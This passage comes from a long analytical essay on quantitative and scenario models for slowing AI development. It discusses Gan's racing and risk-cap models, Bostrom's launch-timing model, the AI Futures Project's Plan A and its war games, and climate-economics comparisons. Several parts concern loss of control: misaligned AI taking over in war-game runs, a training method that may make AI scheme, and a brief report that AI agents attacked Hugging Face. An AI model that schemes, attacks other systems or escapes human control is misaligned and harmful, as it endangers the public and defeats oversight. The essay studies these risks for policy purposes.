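The last row averages two calculations, because the share depends on which cause Gan removes first. In the original scenario, removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between racing and coordination. If companies already account for all the harm they do, removing the prize closes only the remaining 39%. The two causes reinforce each other, since a company that ignores two thirds of the harm it does is more willing to take risks for the prize.

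The calibration fails when the risk is below about 12%. At those levels, no value of κ makes companies choose to put half their computing power into research, because discounting and disregard for the others' losses would already make them go faster. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so Gan expects the right input to be higher. Still, someone who broadly agrees with the median researcher can't use his explanation of the race.

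It also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Spreading the same 75% risk over less time makes each month more dangerous, so finishing sooner avoids more risk. If all its rivals put 50% of their computing power into research, a company would then do better by either nearly stopping or going as fast as possible. This is a serious limitation because the AI Futures Model's median forecasts for the same period range from 9 to 18 months. Gan can still keep κ at its original value and let the companies choose their own speed. With a nine-month takeoff, they put 95% of their computing power into research and finish in seven months, with a 77% risk. The best rule for all the companies to follow takes 63 months and leaves a 10% risk. The model therefore still supports slowing down, although it no longer reproduces the assumed race.

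Both papers are recent preprints, and Gan describes their numbers as illustrations that follow from the chosen scenario. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked all the results himself.

### A cap on risk and a limit on delay

Governments may not be able to delay AI for 69 months, because a foreign rival could take the lead. In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan therefore limits the delay to 12 months. He examines whether a regulator can promise to stay within that limit and also keep the monthly hazard below a fixed cap, which he sets at about 5% for the three companies together.

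Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard about 57 times the cap. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard almost six times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is too short, and no policy can keep both promises.

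Gan also describes a policy that keeps them if productivity is at least 69% of his assumed value. For the first 12 months, companies put all their computing power into safety. They then follow the original development path a year late. Their computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it, and the rest can go to safety. This leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe if productivity is at the 69% minimum, and 2% if it matches Gan's assumption. Customers lose all AI services from these companies until the takeoff ends, or 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

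In these models, how companies use a delay can matter more than how long it lasts. In the racing paper, the best common rule with a 12-month delay still leaves a 47% risk. Here, the same delay and productivity leave a 2% risk. The first rule keeps safety research at 5% of computing power throughout, while the second devotes a whole year and most of the spare computing power to it.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so a regulator would have to leave either the risk or the delay uncertain. A rule that fixes how companies use computing power also fixes the completion date but leaves the risk uncertain, while a cap on hazard leaves the delay uncertain. Gan's version of the cap slows development whenever the hazard reaches the limit. If research is half as productive as he assumes, this would delay completion by 25 months instead of 12. A monthly cap is also a weak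 guarantee by itself, because a hazard that stayed at the limit for all 30 months would add up to a 77% risk.

The 12-month limit assumes that the rival keeps developing AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a joint pause with a rival country that is six months behind. At first, the rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Computing power grows during the pause, so after two years the rival would need less than six months. In the paper's example, inspections strict enough to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months, or about 32 months if inspections cost half as much. Both periods depend on assumed values for what each country gains, but they are much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

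### Whose lives count?

McAleese maximises humanity's chance of survival, and Gan's common rule maximises the value of AI companies. Bostrom (2026), in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what is best for people alive today. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die if nobody develops better medicine.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases life expectancy when

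(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

In the model, launching the AI increases life expectancy if the risk of dying from it is below about 97%. The threshold is so high partly because the model gives a year in the distant future the same weight as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 expected years after a successful launch are worth about 33 and the 40 expected without a launch are worth about 18, so the threshold falls to about 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to about 72%.

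In practice, people can also delay the launch. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because it soon removes most of the risk, and very slow progress does too because waiting then reduces the risk only a little.

The best delay depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom credits Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) with the rule that someone who cares about humanity's survival should wait until the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly hazard from everything else. The table below applies this rule with a background hazard of 0.09% a year, close to McAleese's figures for all other dangers. It compares the results with the delay that maximises life expectancy on Bostrom's assumptions,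 without discounting. The initial risk is 50% in every case.

| Proportion of the remaining AI risk that research removes each year | Best delay for the life expectancy of people alive today | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | About 120 years |
| 10% | About 9 years | About 39 years |
| 50% | About 4 years | About 9 years |

In the first column of delays, waiting is harmful because about 2.5% of people die each year. In the second, those deaths count only if humanity dies out. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree by more than a century about when to launch it.

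Discounting can make the best launch date earlier or later. If superintelligence only makes lives longer, a higher discount rate favours waiting, because most of the benefit lies far in the future while the risk of death is immediate. If it also makes life much better, a higher rate favours launching earlier, because impatient people want the improvement soon. People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to favour an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. Bostrom also finds that people who value each extra year less as life gets longer should wait somewhat longer.

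Critics object to presenting such results as a guide to policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for faster AI development and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration even though it sets aside almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he considers its perspective a possible part of a wider view, not the correct one. In a note introducing the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that an analysis of the risk to humanity's survival may never be written.

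Bostrom's practical advice is to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so the best pause often lasts a few months to a few years. He also models a developer that does not know how dangerous its system is but can test it repeatedly. The best plan is then to launch early if the system passes its tests and keep working if it fails, rather than set a fixed date.

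Gan's formula usually favours an earlier pause because it includes the danger of keeping a very capable system while people study it. In his scenario, this state hazard is about 60% a month at the end of a full-speed takeoff. Bostrom tests a version in which the death rate doubles during the pause, which adds only about 0.2% a month and slightly shortens the best pause. The choice between pausing early and pausing late therefore depends heavily on whether a company can safely contain a finished but unreleased system.

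## What does a detailed written scenario add?

Gan's common rule slows three companies at once, but his equations don't specify who would impose it, how anyone would detect cheating, or whether the rule would survive a change of government. Writers of a detailed scenario have to answer such questions. They choose one value for each strategic parameter, such as the year in which AI research becomes automated, and then describe what governments, companies and AI systems do next, month by month or year by year. The result is an integrated model in prose. It can include things that are hard to put into an equation, such as a president's fear of falling behind China, but it covers only one of the many combinations of values that a simulation would run.

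### A forecast and a recommendation

The best-known scenario of this kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a forecast. It predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a page or two for each period, about 50 pages in all, each time continuing with what they thought most likely to happen next. By the middle of 2027 in the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has automated most of its research and is making progress ten times as fast. China steals one of its AI systems, and the two countries enter an arms race. The story ends either in human extinction or with a few people holding power permanently.

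In July 2026 the same group released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China agree to slow down and it arrives in 2040. The American government does what the authors recommend, while everyone else follows their own interests, even when that means undermining the plan. Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, explains this rule in *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post in which he speaks only for himself.

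Readers can easily mistake a scenario's predictions for recommendations, or the reverse. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything in *Plan A* is a prediction except the main recommendations. For example, he recommends paying every American a dividend from the wealth AI creates, with some of the money going abroad as aid. In the story, foreigners receive less than Americans. He expects that to happen but would prefer equal payments in the long run.

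### The deal

In *Plan A*, Congress passes only modest AI laws in 2027, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the United States makes a deal with China in 2029. Alexander thinks China could plausibly accept. It has many of the same fears about AI, and because it is losing the race, an enforced tie would be an improvement. Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat:

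1. The few companies that design and make advanced chips may send new ones only to licensed data centres.
2. Inspectors trace existing chips through sales records and power use. The authors estimate that they could find 98.5% of them.
3. Developers train new systems only in data centres that publish everything they do. Data centres that serve customers stay private, but slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training.
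4. If the deal collapses, either country can destroy the data centres built since it began. They would have kill switches, and the United States would build its new centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them.

In the scenario, AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while inspectors install their equipment, then continues cautiously. The countries pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use huge numbers of these systems for alignment research. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

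The paper uses this length because a longer delay also has dangers. Arms-control agreements seldom last for many decades, and better technology may eventually let people train dangerous AI on a few hidden computers. China or the United States might also use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project. The paper calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

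Kokotajlo uses the secret project to connect takeoff speed with the chance of enforcing a deal, a connection that neither a takeoff forecast nor a study of treaties would contain by itself. If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest data centres could probably do it in a few months. Anyone who thinks secret projects would defeat the deal should be even more worried about an open race.

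The fourth rule also comes from following the consequences of the others. Chips keep accumulating during the deal, as they do in Gan's pauses, so if the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be faster than one today. Kokotajlo guesses in Lawfare that a hundred times as much computing power makes research ten times as fast, which matches Gan's assumption. With that much more computing power, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about five weeks.

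The scenario also describes changes outside AI companies. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work, most people live on the dividend, and countries limit their economic growth to one doubling a year. Gan's equations don't include voters, but a deal that has to last a decade depends on whether voters tolerate changes like these.

### The authors' odds

The main story would probably leave readers too hopeful, because the plan works in it. The authors give only a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Greenblatt's estimate of 7% for his own Plan A covers only AI takeover, so it is not directly comparable to Kokotajlo's.

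Lawfare's interviewer reported in August that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He lowered his estimate for Plan D, in which companies race without slowing at all, from 30% to 20%.

These figures can go into the same kind of calculation as Greenblatt's. Suppose the risk without Plan A is 60%, an invented figure that fits Kokotajlo's view that loss of control is more likely than not in a race. Raising the chance of Plan A by three percentage points would then lower the overall risk by about 1.4 points (0.03 × 45). The 15% and the 18% are judgements about how often the world would depart from the story, and do not follow from the events in it.

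### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project chose to write a detailed scenario partly to test its own advice. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether each actor has already done everything that serves its interests. If no one can write such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

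An early version of *Plan A* called for the two countries to agree to a pause before either had AI that codes better than the best people. Writing out the scenario showed that a reliable agreement would need ways of checking data centres, many of which did not exist yet. The revised plan added a crash programme to develop them and gave this work higher priority in its advice for the present. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion. The countries could start the pause without it by sending people to check that the chips were switched off, but they would lose the chips' economic value until the equipment was ready.

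Laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause are another example. At the turning point of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain doesn't know whether its newest system is aligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The system makes research 50 times as fast, so those two months equal about eight years of research at the normal pace. OpenBrain can continue and risk losing control of the system, or stop and lose its lead. The threat of a lawsuit does little to change that choice. The AI Futures Project accepts that such laws could still help with other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, but supporters should then write a scenario that shows the laws helping.

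Passing the test doesn't show that a policy is good. The paper compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits when bidding for a contract, which helps the client reject bad bids but doesn't guarantee a good building. One reader objected that governments often act on a leader's pride or whims, so a scenario in which they all follow their interests may be wrong about the decisions that matter.

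War games test a plan harder, because other people try to break it. The AI Futures Project has run about 100, with players acting as governments, companies and AI systems. In about ten, the United States and China had already agreed informally to something like Plan A, and these games went much better on average. But roughly two of them failed in a similar way. The countries limited computing power without making research transparent, and so few people could work with advanced AI that they made little progress on alignment. A new American government then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

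These games are more useful for finding ways to fail than for measuring how often failure would happen. The person playing the AI systems decides whether those systems are aligned, so the results are not evidence of how hard alignment is. The Plan A games also begin after the hardest diplomatic step, reaching an agreement, so their better outcomes don't show that anyone could reach one.

### When countries disagree about a safety case

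The authors think that Plan A would most likely fail because regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake. A company would first have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument that its system is safe enough to build. Kokotajlo works through one example with 80,000 Hours:

1. The deal has held for several years, and alignment research has made real progress.
2. A new American president strongly supports AI, and some American companies say they can now reach superintelligence safely.
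3. China and European countries read the safety case and are not fully convinced.
4. They could destroy the new American data centres, but they would lose their own in return and badly damage their economies. Since the companies are probably right, they do nothing.
5. The United States goes ahead, and everyone hopes that the safety case is correct.

Kokotajlo considers even this much better than the present race, because scientists and rival companies would have had years to criticise the safety case, and other countries would have intervened if they had thought the danger extreme. But the threat of destruction would give no protection if the safety case misled those countries as well as the American regulator.

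The threat also weakens as economies come to depend on AI. Suppose that in 2031 a government considers losing its data centres as bad as a 5% chance of catastrophe, and in 2036 as bad as a 20% chance. If a rival planned a launch with a 10% risk of catastrophe, the government would intervene in 2031 but not in 2036. Kokotajlo agrees that the loss would become more harmful, but he thinks this is useful because it keeps countries from threatening one another's data centres over ordinary trade disputes.

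### What a single path hides

A story with ten turning points, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only about an 11% chance of happening as written. It may feel much more likely because people tend to judge events as more probable when they can easily imagine them, a tendency psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project admits that this may influence writers as well as readers, and considers excessive attachment to one story perhaps the biggest risk of the method. A calculation like Carlsmith's shows the probability of each step, which is hard to do in a story without making it awkward to read.

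The scenarios match even their writers' own forecasts only loosely. Kokotajlo's median date was 2027 when work on *AI 2027* began, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. *Plan A* uses Larsen's median, 2030, as its default date. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so he gives about an even chance that a deal made in 2029 would come too late to prevent it. He now wishes the story had begun with serious American regulation, followed by an invitation to China to match it, which would bring some benefit at once and make the offer more believable.

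Other paths are missing. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted more attention to a world in which AI's self-improvement stalls. In that world, slowing AI down might delay useful inventions for little gain in safety. Alexander partly concedes the point, writing that he is wrong about everything if AI is heading only for modest inventions in the 2040s.

The authors address this by writing more scenarios with different default dates, and *Plan A* has side branches in which a country cheats or a regulator makes a mistake. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), instead starts with five contrasting scenarios that combine six uncertainties. It leaves out any new British policy so that officials can test the same policy in each scenario. Five scenarios still cover little of the range, since even two possible values for each uncertainty would give 64 combinations.

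### Chips or algorithms?

Critics of *Plan A* disagree most about algorithms. The plan lets companies build more chips but is meant to slow the invention of better methods. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expects more efficient methods to make superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, as does one critic of the moratorium in Martin's grid. The reader argues that everyone will have these methods if all research is public, and would make it a crime to share advanced AI research with people who lack a security clearance.

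The authors reply that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge safety cases, and that the plan includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Companies might do less research if they had to share the results with rivals. But scientists also like to publish, and a podcast host reports that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, found this objection compelling. Dean said that regulators would have to do most of the work.

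Another reader doubted that regulators could control the spread of new ideas, and wrote a short scenario to show why. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and academics notice that its AI seems subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the method may make AI more likely to scheme, but the president is busy with other crises. The reader concludes that this kind of regulation could at most halve the speed of progress, and that governments would be much better at controlling physical objects such as chips and factories. This scenario is no more certain to happen than the one in *Plan A*, but it shows that the plan depends on regulators recognising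 a dangerous idea and acting before others copy it.

Some critics would therefore reverse the plan by restricting new chips and allowing more progress in algorithms. One critic thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Davidson favours a similar approach because, if the deal collapsed, countries would need years to build more chips, whereas under *Plan A* they might already have a huge supply.

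Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but gives three reasons for preferring his own version. Countries can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy chips. New methods are also more likely than extra chips to make existing safety techniques fail. Finally, a safer kind of AI might need ten times as much computing power, which developers would have only if they had kept building data centres. The choice depends partly on whether governments would destroy the chips, because otherwise the extra supply makes a failed deal more dangerous.

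### Plan S

The main alternative offered alongside Plan A is Plan S ("shut it all down"). Kokotajlo recommends it to anyone who is very afraid that regulators will approve a dangerous system, because nobody would be building one under Plan S. He prefers Plan A mainly because he expects any deal to break down eventually. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. If Plan S ended after a similar period, the race would resume with less alignment research done than under Plan A. Plan A would also bring most of AI's economic benefits sooner, and its public projects could advance just fast enough to stay ahead of a secret one.

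The reader who wrote the Indian scenario suggests that countries could make a shutdown last by destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. Even if the deal then failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate another agreement. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. The author's main worry was a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little under Plan A but could slowly overtake a world that had stopped developing AI. The reader thought spies would probably find such a project, and that its AI would have few robots or data centres to seize.

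Plan A was tested more thoroughly than Plan S. Its scenario covers more than a decade and has long supplements on economics, verification and alignment research. The Plan S story, according to its author, has less detail and an ambiguous ending. Kokotajlo would move towards Plan S if he became convinced that countries could keep a stable agreement for decades. He would move towards a faster plan if even a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting China not to cheat.

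## Why are integrated models rarer than parameter estimates?

AI strategists appear to publish far more estimates of single parameters than models that combine them, though this is hard to show. The cause of the imbalance matters because a shortage of data calls for a different remedy than a shortage of money or interested customers.

### Has anyone counted?

Nobody seems to have counted both kinds of work, so the claim that integrated models are rarer depends on reviewers' impressions. Maas thinks most research has gone into strategic parameters, but he includes abstract models and wargames in that research. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasting from computing power as a young field with few independent models, most of them by single teams or individuals. That shortage covers simple timeline models as well as integrated ones. Their report isn't a systematic review. They note that most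 of the literature appears in blogs, forums and prediction platforms rather than indexed journals, so anyone counting would first have to decide which blog posts to include.

The count would also depend on the unit. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. If a separate study estimated each one, there would be 33 parameter estimates for one integrated model and nothing would be missing, so a large ratio is not by itself a sign of a problem. Better signs would be important decisions that no model covers, or influential models that nobody has checked. There is some evidence of poor checking. Outsiders do sometimes test the AI Futures Project's work, as in Titotal's critique and Kwa's simpler model, but Sarma and colleagues report that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce influential models or find errors in their code.

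People also combine parameter estimates much more often than they publish models for doing so. A foundation that pays for the two-year project has acted on some combination of views about arrival, takeoff and alignment, even if nobody wrote it down. Greenblatt's risk figures for his five plans are a published example of such a judgement, since he gives no equations that produce them. Nobody outside the major funders knows how many of them keep private models, so the claim that integrated models are rare can only be about published work. Titotal could find mistakes in a model because it was published, but outsiders can't check a judgement that a grantmaker never wrote down.

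### The decision models of 2026

Published decision models have become more common this year. In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan cites five other works from 2026 on related questions, including Bostrom's on the timing of superintelligence. Koh and Sanguanmoo study how to limit the speed of a technology when nobody knows how people will learn about its dangers, and find that a limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee. Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate state hazard from step hazard. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh, model races in which the rival responds strategically. Gan's own three papers bring the total to eight in less than a year.

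These papers model the choice between actions, but they concentrate on how fast to develop a dangerous technology and how rivals compete over it. The foundation could not use Gan's equations to choose between its two projects. His results also can't be used to test the AI Futures Project's judgements, because he took those as inputs. Models that cover arrival, takeoff and alignment, compare several kinds of action and stay up to date still seem to be rare.

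### Do too many combinations get in the way?

Several explanations are plausible. Each requires that some difficulty is real and has stopped people from building integrated models. There is much better evidence that the difficulties exist than that they have had this effect.

One difficulty is that the number of possible combinations multiplies with each added variable. In *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield studied whether European Union competition law, which restricts cartels and abuses of market power, would still work as AI advances. They considered six variables one at a time. They expect very capable AI to weaken enforcement, because companies could use it to hide a cartel. Fast development would also weaken enforcement, because a fine imposed years later can't bring back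 competitors who have left the market. Enforcement would be easier if computing power were the main bottleneck, because regulators can measure and divide it more easily than talent or data.

In a related paper, Hua and Belfield used five variables, according to Convergence Analysis. Four have three possible values each. The other, which covers whether developers are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate, has six. The number of combinations is

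3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486

Hua and Belfield reduced the work by judging each variable separately, which takes 18 judgements (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 6) instead of 486.

Estimating one variable at a time saves a lot of work but hides how the variables interact. In the Verfassungsblog article, a single dominant developer makes enforcement easier because regulators can prove its market power. But if that developer is a state that can claim immunity, the law may not apply to it, however dominant it is. Hua and Belfield conclude that enforcement remains strong in many scenarios, but this may not hold for most combinations of variables, even if it holds for each variable alone. If five independent variables each had a two-thirds chance of being favourable, and enforcement needed all five, it would work in only 13% of cases.

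*Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14 parameters, including how widely AI systems have spread, how intense the race is, which region leads and which international bodies exist. These parameters have 47 possible values in total, which make 15,116,544 combinations. Someone who spent one minute on each combination would need about 126 working years.

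Kilian and his colleagues instead surveyed experts from the public and private sectors and used general morphological analysis, a computer-aided method for finding values that fit together. If two parameters have three values each, and one value of the first can't occur with one value of the second, ruling out that pair removes a ninth of all the combinations, or about 1.7 million. Checking every pair of values would take only about 1,000 judgements. They ended up with four scenarios, which they called "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence", and wrote a description of each.

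With only four scenarios, a planner can test a strategy in each one. But because the scenarios represent clusters of expert forecasts, they are only as reliable as those forecasts, as Convergence Analysis points out. A planner would also have to work out separately how each strategy changes the risk of catastrophe.

Convergence Analysis puts the upper limit for reasoning through every combination at about four to six parameters. That limit applies to comparing scenarios by hand, so it doesn't explain well why numerical models are rare. A computer can draw values at random instead of visiting every combination, and the accuracy of the average then depends on the number of draws and how much the results vary. With 10,000 runs, the typical sampling error in a probability near 50% is half a percentage point, whether the model has five parameters or 50. Choosing the equations and deciding how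 the inputs are related are harder, and more computing power can't do either.

### Missing data and missing scores

Data are scarcest on alignment, and the main numerical models of timelines and takeoff leave it out. This may be because modellers include what they can measure, but they may also have been interested in other questions. *GATE*, for example, is meant to show the economic effects of automation.

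Modellers can also work without the missing numbers. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) diagrams the main ways a superintelligent AI could seize control. It uses fault trees, which trace a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it, and influence diagrams, which also show decisions that could prevent it. The diagram is meant to guide action even before anyone assigns probabilities to it. Models designed for decisions about AI risk have therefore existed for at least ten years.

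Another way is to treat the unknown number as a range and look for a policy that works throughout it. Gan does this for safety research, and his results suggest how much a measurement would be worth. His main policy reduces the value customers get from five years of AI services by 13%, and it still works if safety research is somewhat less productive than he assumes. If a regulator knew that the productivity he assumes was right, another policy could keep the same limits with a loss of only 4.1%. The lack of data on alignment is well documented and certainly makes models less accurate, but the claim that it keeps people from building them is conjecture.

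The final outputs of integrated models are also very hard to score. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event, so past AGI forecasts have no track record. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. But timeline forecasts are just as hard to score, and many are still published.

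The difficulty of testing predictions could discourage modellers more than forecasters. People can score a timeline forecaster on earlier milestones, such as the length of tasks AI can complete next year. A decision model compares the results of different actions, but people can observe the result of only one. Suppose a model estimates a 20% risk of catastrophe with a pause and a 40% risk without one. If countries pause and avoid catastrophe, that outcome only weakly tests the 20% estimate and doesn't test the 40% estimate. Whether this has discouraged anyone is conjecture.

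### The work of building and updating

Integrated models take a lot of work to build. Meyer describes weeks of manual effort to turn an argument into a network of probabilities. Convergence Analysis considers MTAIR's approach fragile because it requires a lot of upfront work, all of which has to be done correctly. MTAIR has 26 main parameters, each with its own smaller ones, and the project did not finish collecting experts' probabilities. Convergence Analysis also doubts that a simple diagram of causes could capture events as complex and unprecedented as an AI catastrophe. If it could not, some of the work would be wasted.

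Integrated models also need several kinds of expertise. *GATE* combines computer science with economics, so it has to explain AI development to economists and economic ideas to AI researchers. Meyer thinks the technical, policy and strategy communities in AI safety work with incompatible frameworks. Anyone who wants to link time horizons to treaties has to deal with this incompatibility, which a specialist in time horizons can avoid.

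AI also changes while people are modelling it. Sarma and colleagues report that four AI companies released major new systems within 25 days in late 2025. The International AI Safety Report, an annual scientific review, needed two updates between its first edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. When METR tests a new system, it can add a point to its chart, but someone maintaining an integrated model has to decide whether the result also changes the model's estimates of takeoff speed, one country's lead over another and the time available for safety research.

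The best-documented difficulty in building integrated models is the labour involved. As a rough test, if labour is the main obstacle, integrated models should become more common as AI systems take over some of the work. This seems to be happening. Meyer and Gan both had language models do part of the work, and eight papers on closely related questions have appeared in 2026.

But demand for such models rose at the same time. In 2026, the AI Futures Project and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both proposed ways to slow AI development, and Gan wrote his paper to analyse proposals of this kind. If modellers were responding mainly to this debate, they might have written just as many papers without AI's help, so the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

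### Values and rewards

A decision model needs a measure of success, and people disagree about what to value. In Bostrom's model, for example, the best launch date depends heavily on whether he counts only people alive today. This could discourage modellers who don't want to take sides, although they can leave the choice to their readers. Gan reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss to customers separately, without converting one into the other, so a government and a company could use the same results to choose different policies.

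Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to make clear whether experts disagree about facts, models or values. A decision model would help, because two people could enter the same facts and see whether they still prefer different actions. Disagreement about values is well documented and explains why no single model will satisfy everyone, but there is much less reason to think it explains why so few people build decision models.

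Integrated models may also be rare because they are poorly rewarded, but this explanation is harder to assess. Sarma and colleagues report little investment in alternative models and urge American research agencies and private funders to support a wider range of methods and independent testing. But they are discussing AGI forecasting in general, and their evidence doesn't show that building an integrated model is worse for a career than running a survey. Some combined models have done well. Open Philanthropy published Carlsmith's and Davidson's reports, and Kilian and colleagues published theirs in the academic journal *Futures*. The explanation remains conjecture until someone compares grant applications and hiring decisions, or interviews people who started a model and gave up.

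### Climate economics as a comparison

Climate economists faced many of the same difficulties and built integrated models anyway. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s. *GATE* borrows the term "integrated assessment model" from this field. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes DICE as the most influential model of this type. In outline, it joins the economy and the climate in a loop:

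1. Labour, capital and technology determine the world's economic output.
2. Production releases carbon dioxide, except for the share of emissions that people pay to avoid.
3. Some of the carbon stays in the atmosphere and the rest moves into the oceans. The carbon in the atmosphere raises the temperature.
4. Warming reduces economic output.
5. A planner chooses how much to save and how far to cut emissions in order to maximise welfare over time, with less weight on later years.

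The fourth step needs an equation for damages. In the 2016 version of DICE, the share of output lost is about

0.236% × *T*²

where *T* is the amount of warming in degrees Celsius. Warming of 3°C then costs 2.1% of output, and 6°C costs 8.5%. A modeller can also add one extra tonne of carbon dioxide and calculate today's value of all the consumption that people lose as a result. This is the social cost of carbon.

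Governments wanted this number because they had to make decisions that depended on it. American agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected new fuel-economy standards, partly because the government had put no value on reducing carbon emissions. A group of agencies then used DICE and two similar models to produce official values, which they published in 2010. The results depended heavily on the discount rate:

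| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years | Official value per tonne emitted in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8 | $5 |
| 3% | $52 | $21 |
| 2.5% | $85 | $35 |

In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck argued that such models are close to useless for analysing policy. His main complaint was that their equations give an impression of knowledge and precision that the inputs can't support. Modellers choose inputs such as the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, although these have huge effects on the results. He also thought that the equations for damages had no basis in theory or data, and that the models could not help with the most important question, the chance of a climate catastrophe. Nobody has observed a modern economy after 6°C of warming, so a damage curve that matched Nordhaus's at low temperatures but then rose much faster would fit the available observations about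 as well.

Modellers usually reply that governments have to decide anyway. A regulator who refuses to use a model still puts some value on a tonne of carbon, possibly zero. With an explicit model, critics can at least see the assumptions and change them. Modellers also say that a bad equation should be replaced with a better one, and that they should report a range of results instead of a single number. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), for example, adds AI to the 2023 version of DICE and repeats the calculation with three other discount rates, because economists still disagree about which to use.

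These replies justify using a model, but they don't fully answer Pindyck. Trying several discount rates shows how much the rate matters, but trying several damage curves is less helpful if all of them are guesses, because the true result could lie outside their range. Officials may also treat a central value of $21 as a measurement once it has appeared in enough regulations.

His objection is even stronger for AI. Climate modellers can check much of the loop against long records of emissions and temperatures, even if they have to guess at extreme damages. AI risk modellers have no comparable records of how a misaligned system leads to a catastrophe or of the effect of safety research.

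Yet climate models are not rare, despite poor inputs, disputes about values, and outputs that nobody can score for decades. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* lists several others in active use, including a 12-region version of DICE and a model simple enough to give a formula for the best carbon tax. These difficulties therefore can't fully explain why integrated models are rare in AI strategy.

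Climate economists have also had more than thirty years to build on one another's work. Researchers who wanted to add AI to DICE could start from existing equations and estimates. Epoch AI designed *GATE* so that others could put its account of AI development into different economic models, but *GATE* dates only from 2025.

Official demand may be just as important. American regulators needed a price for carbon, but AI strategists don't seem to have had a government customer with a similar need. That could change if governments adopt the AI Futures Project's proposal to cap the existential risk each company poses, for example at 1% a month. Outside assessors would then need some kind of integrated model to turn evidence about a company's systems, security and safety research into a monthly probability of catastrophe.

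## Can strategists choose well without an integrated model?

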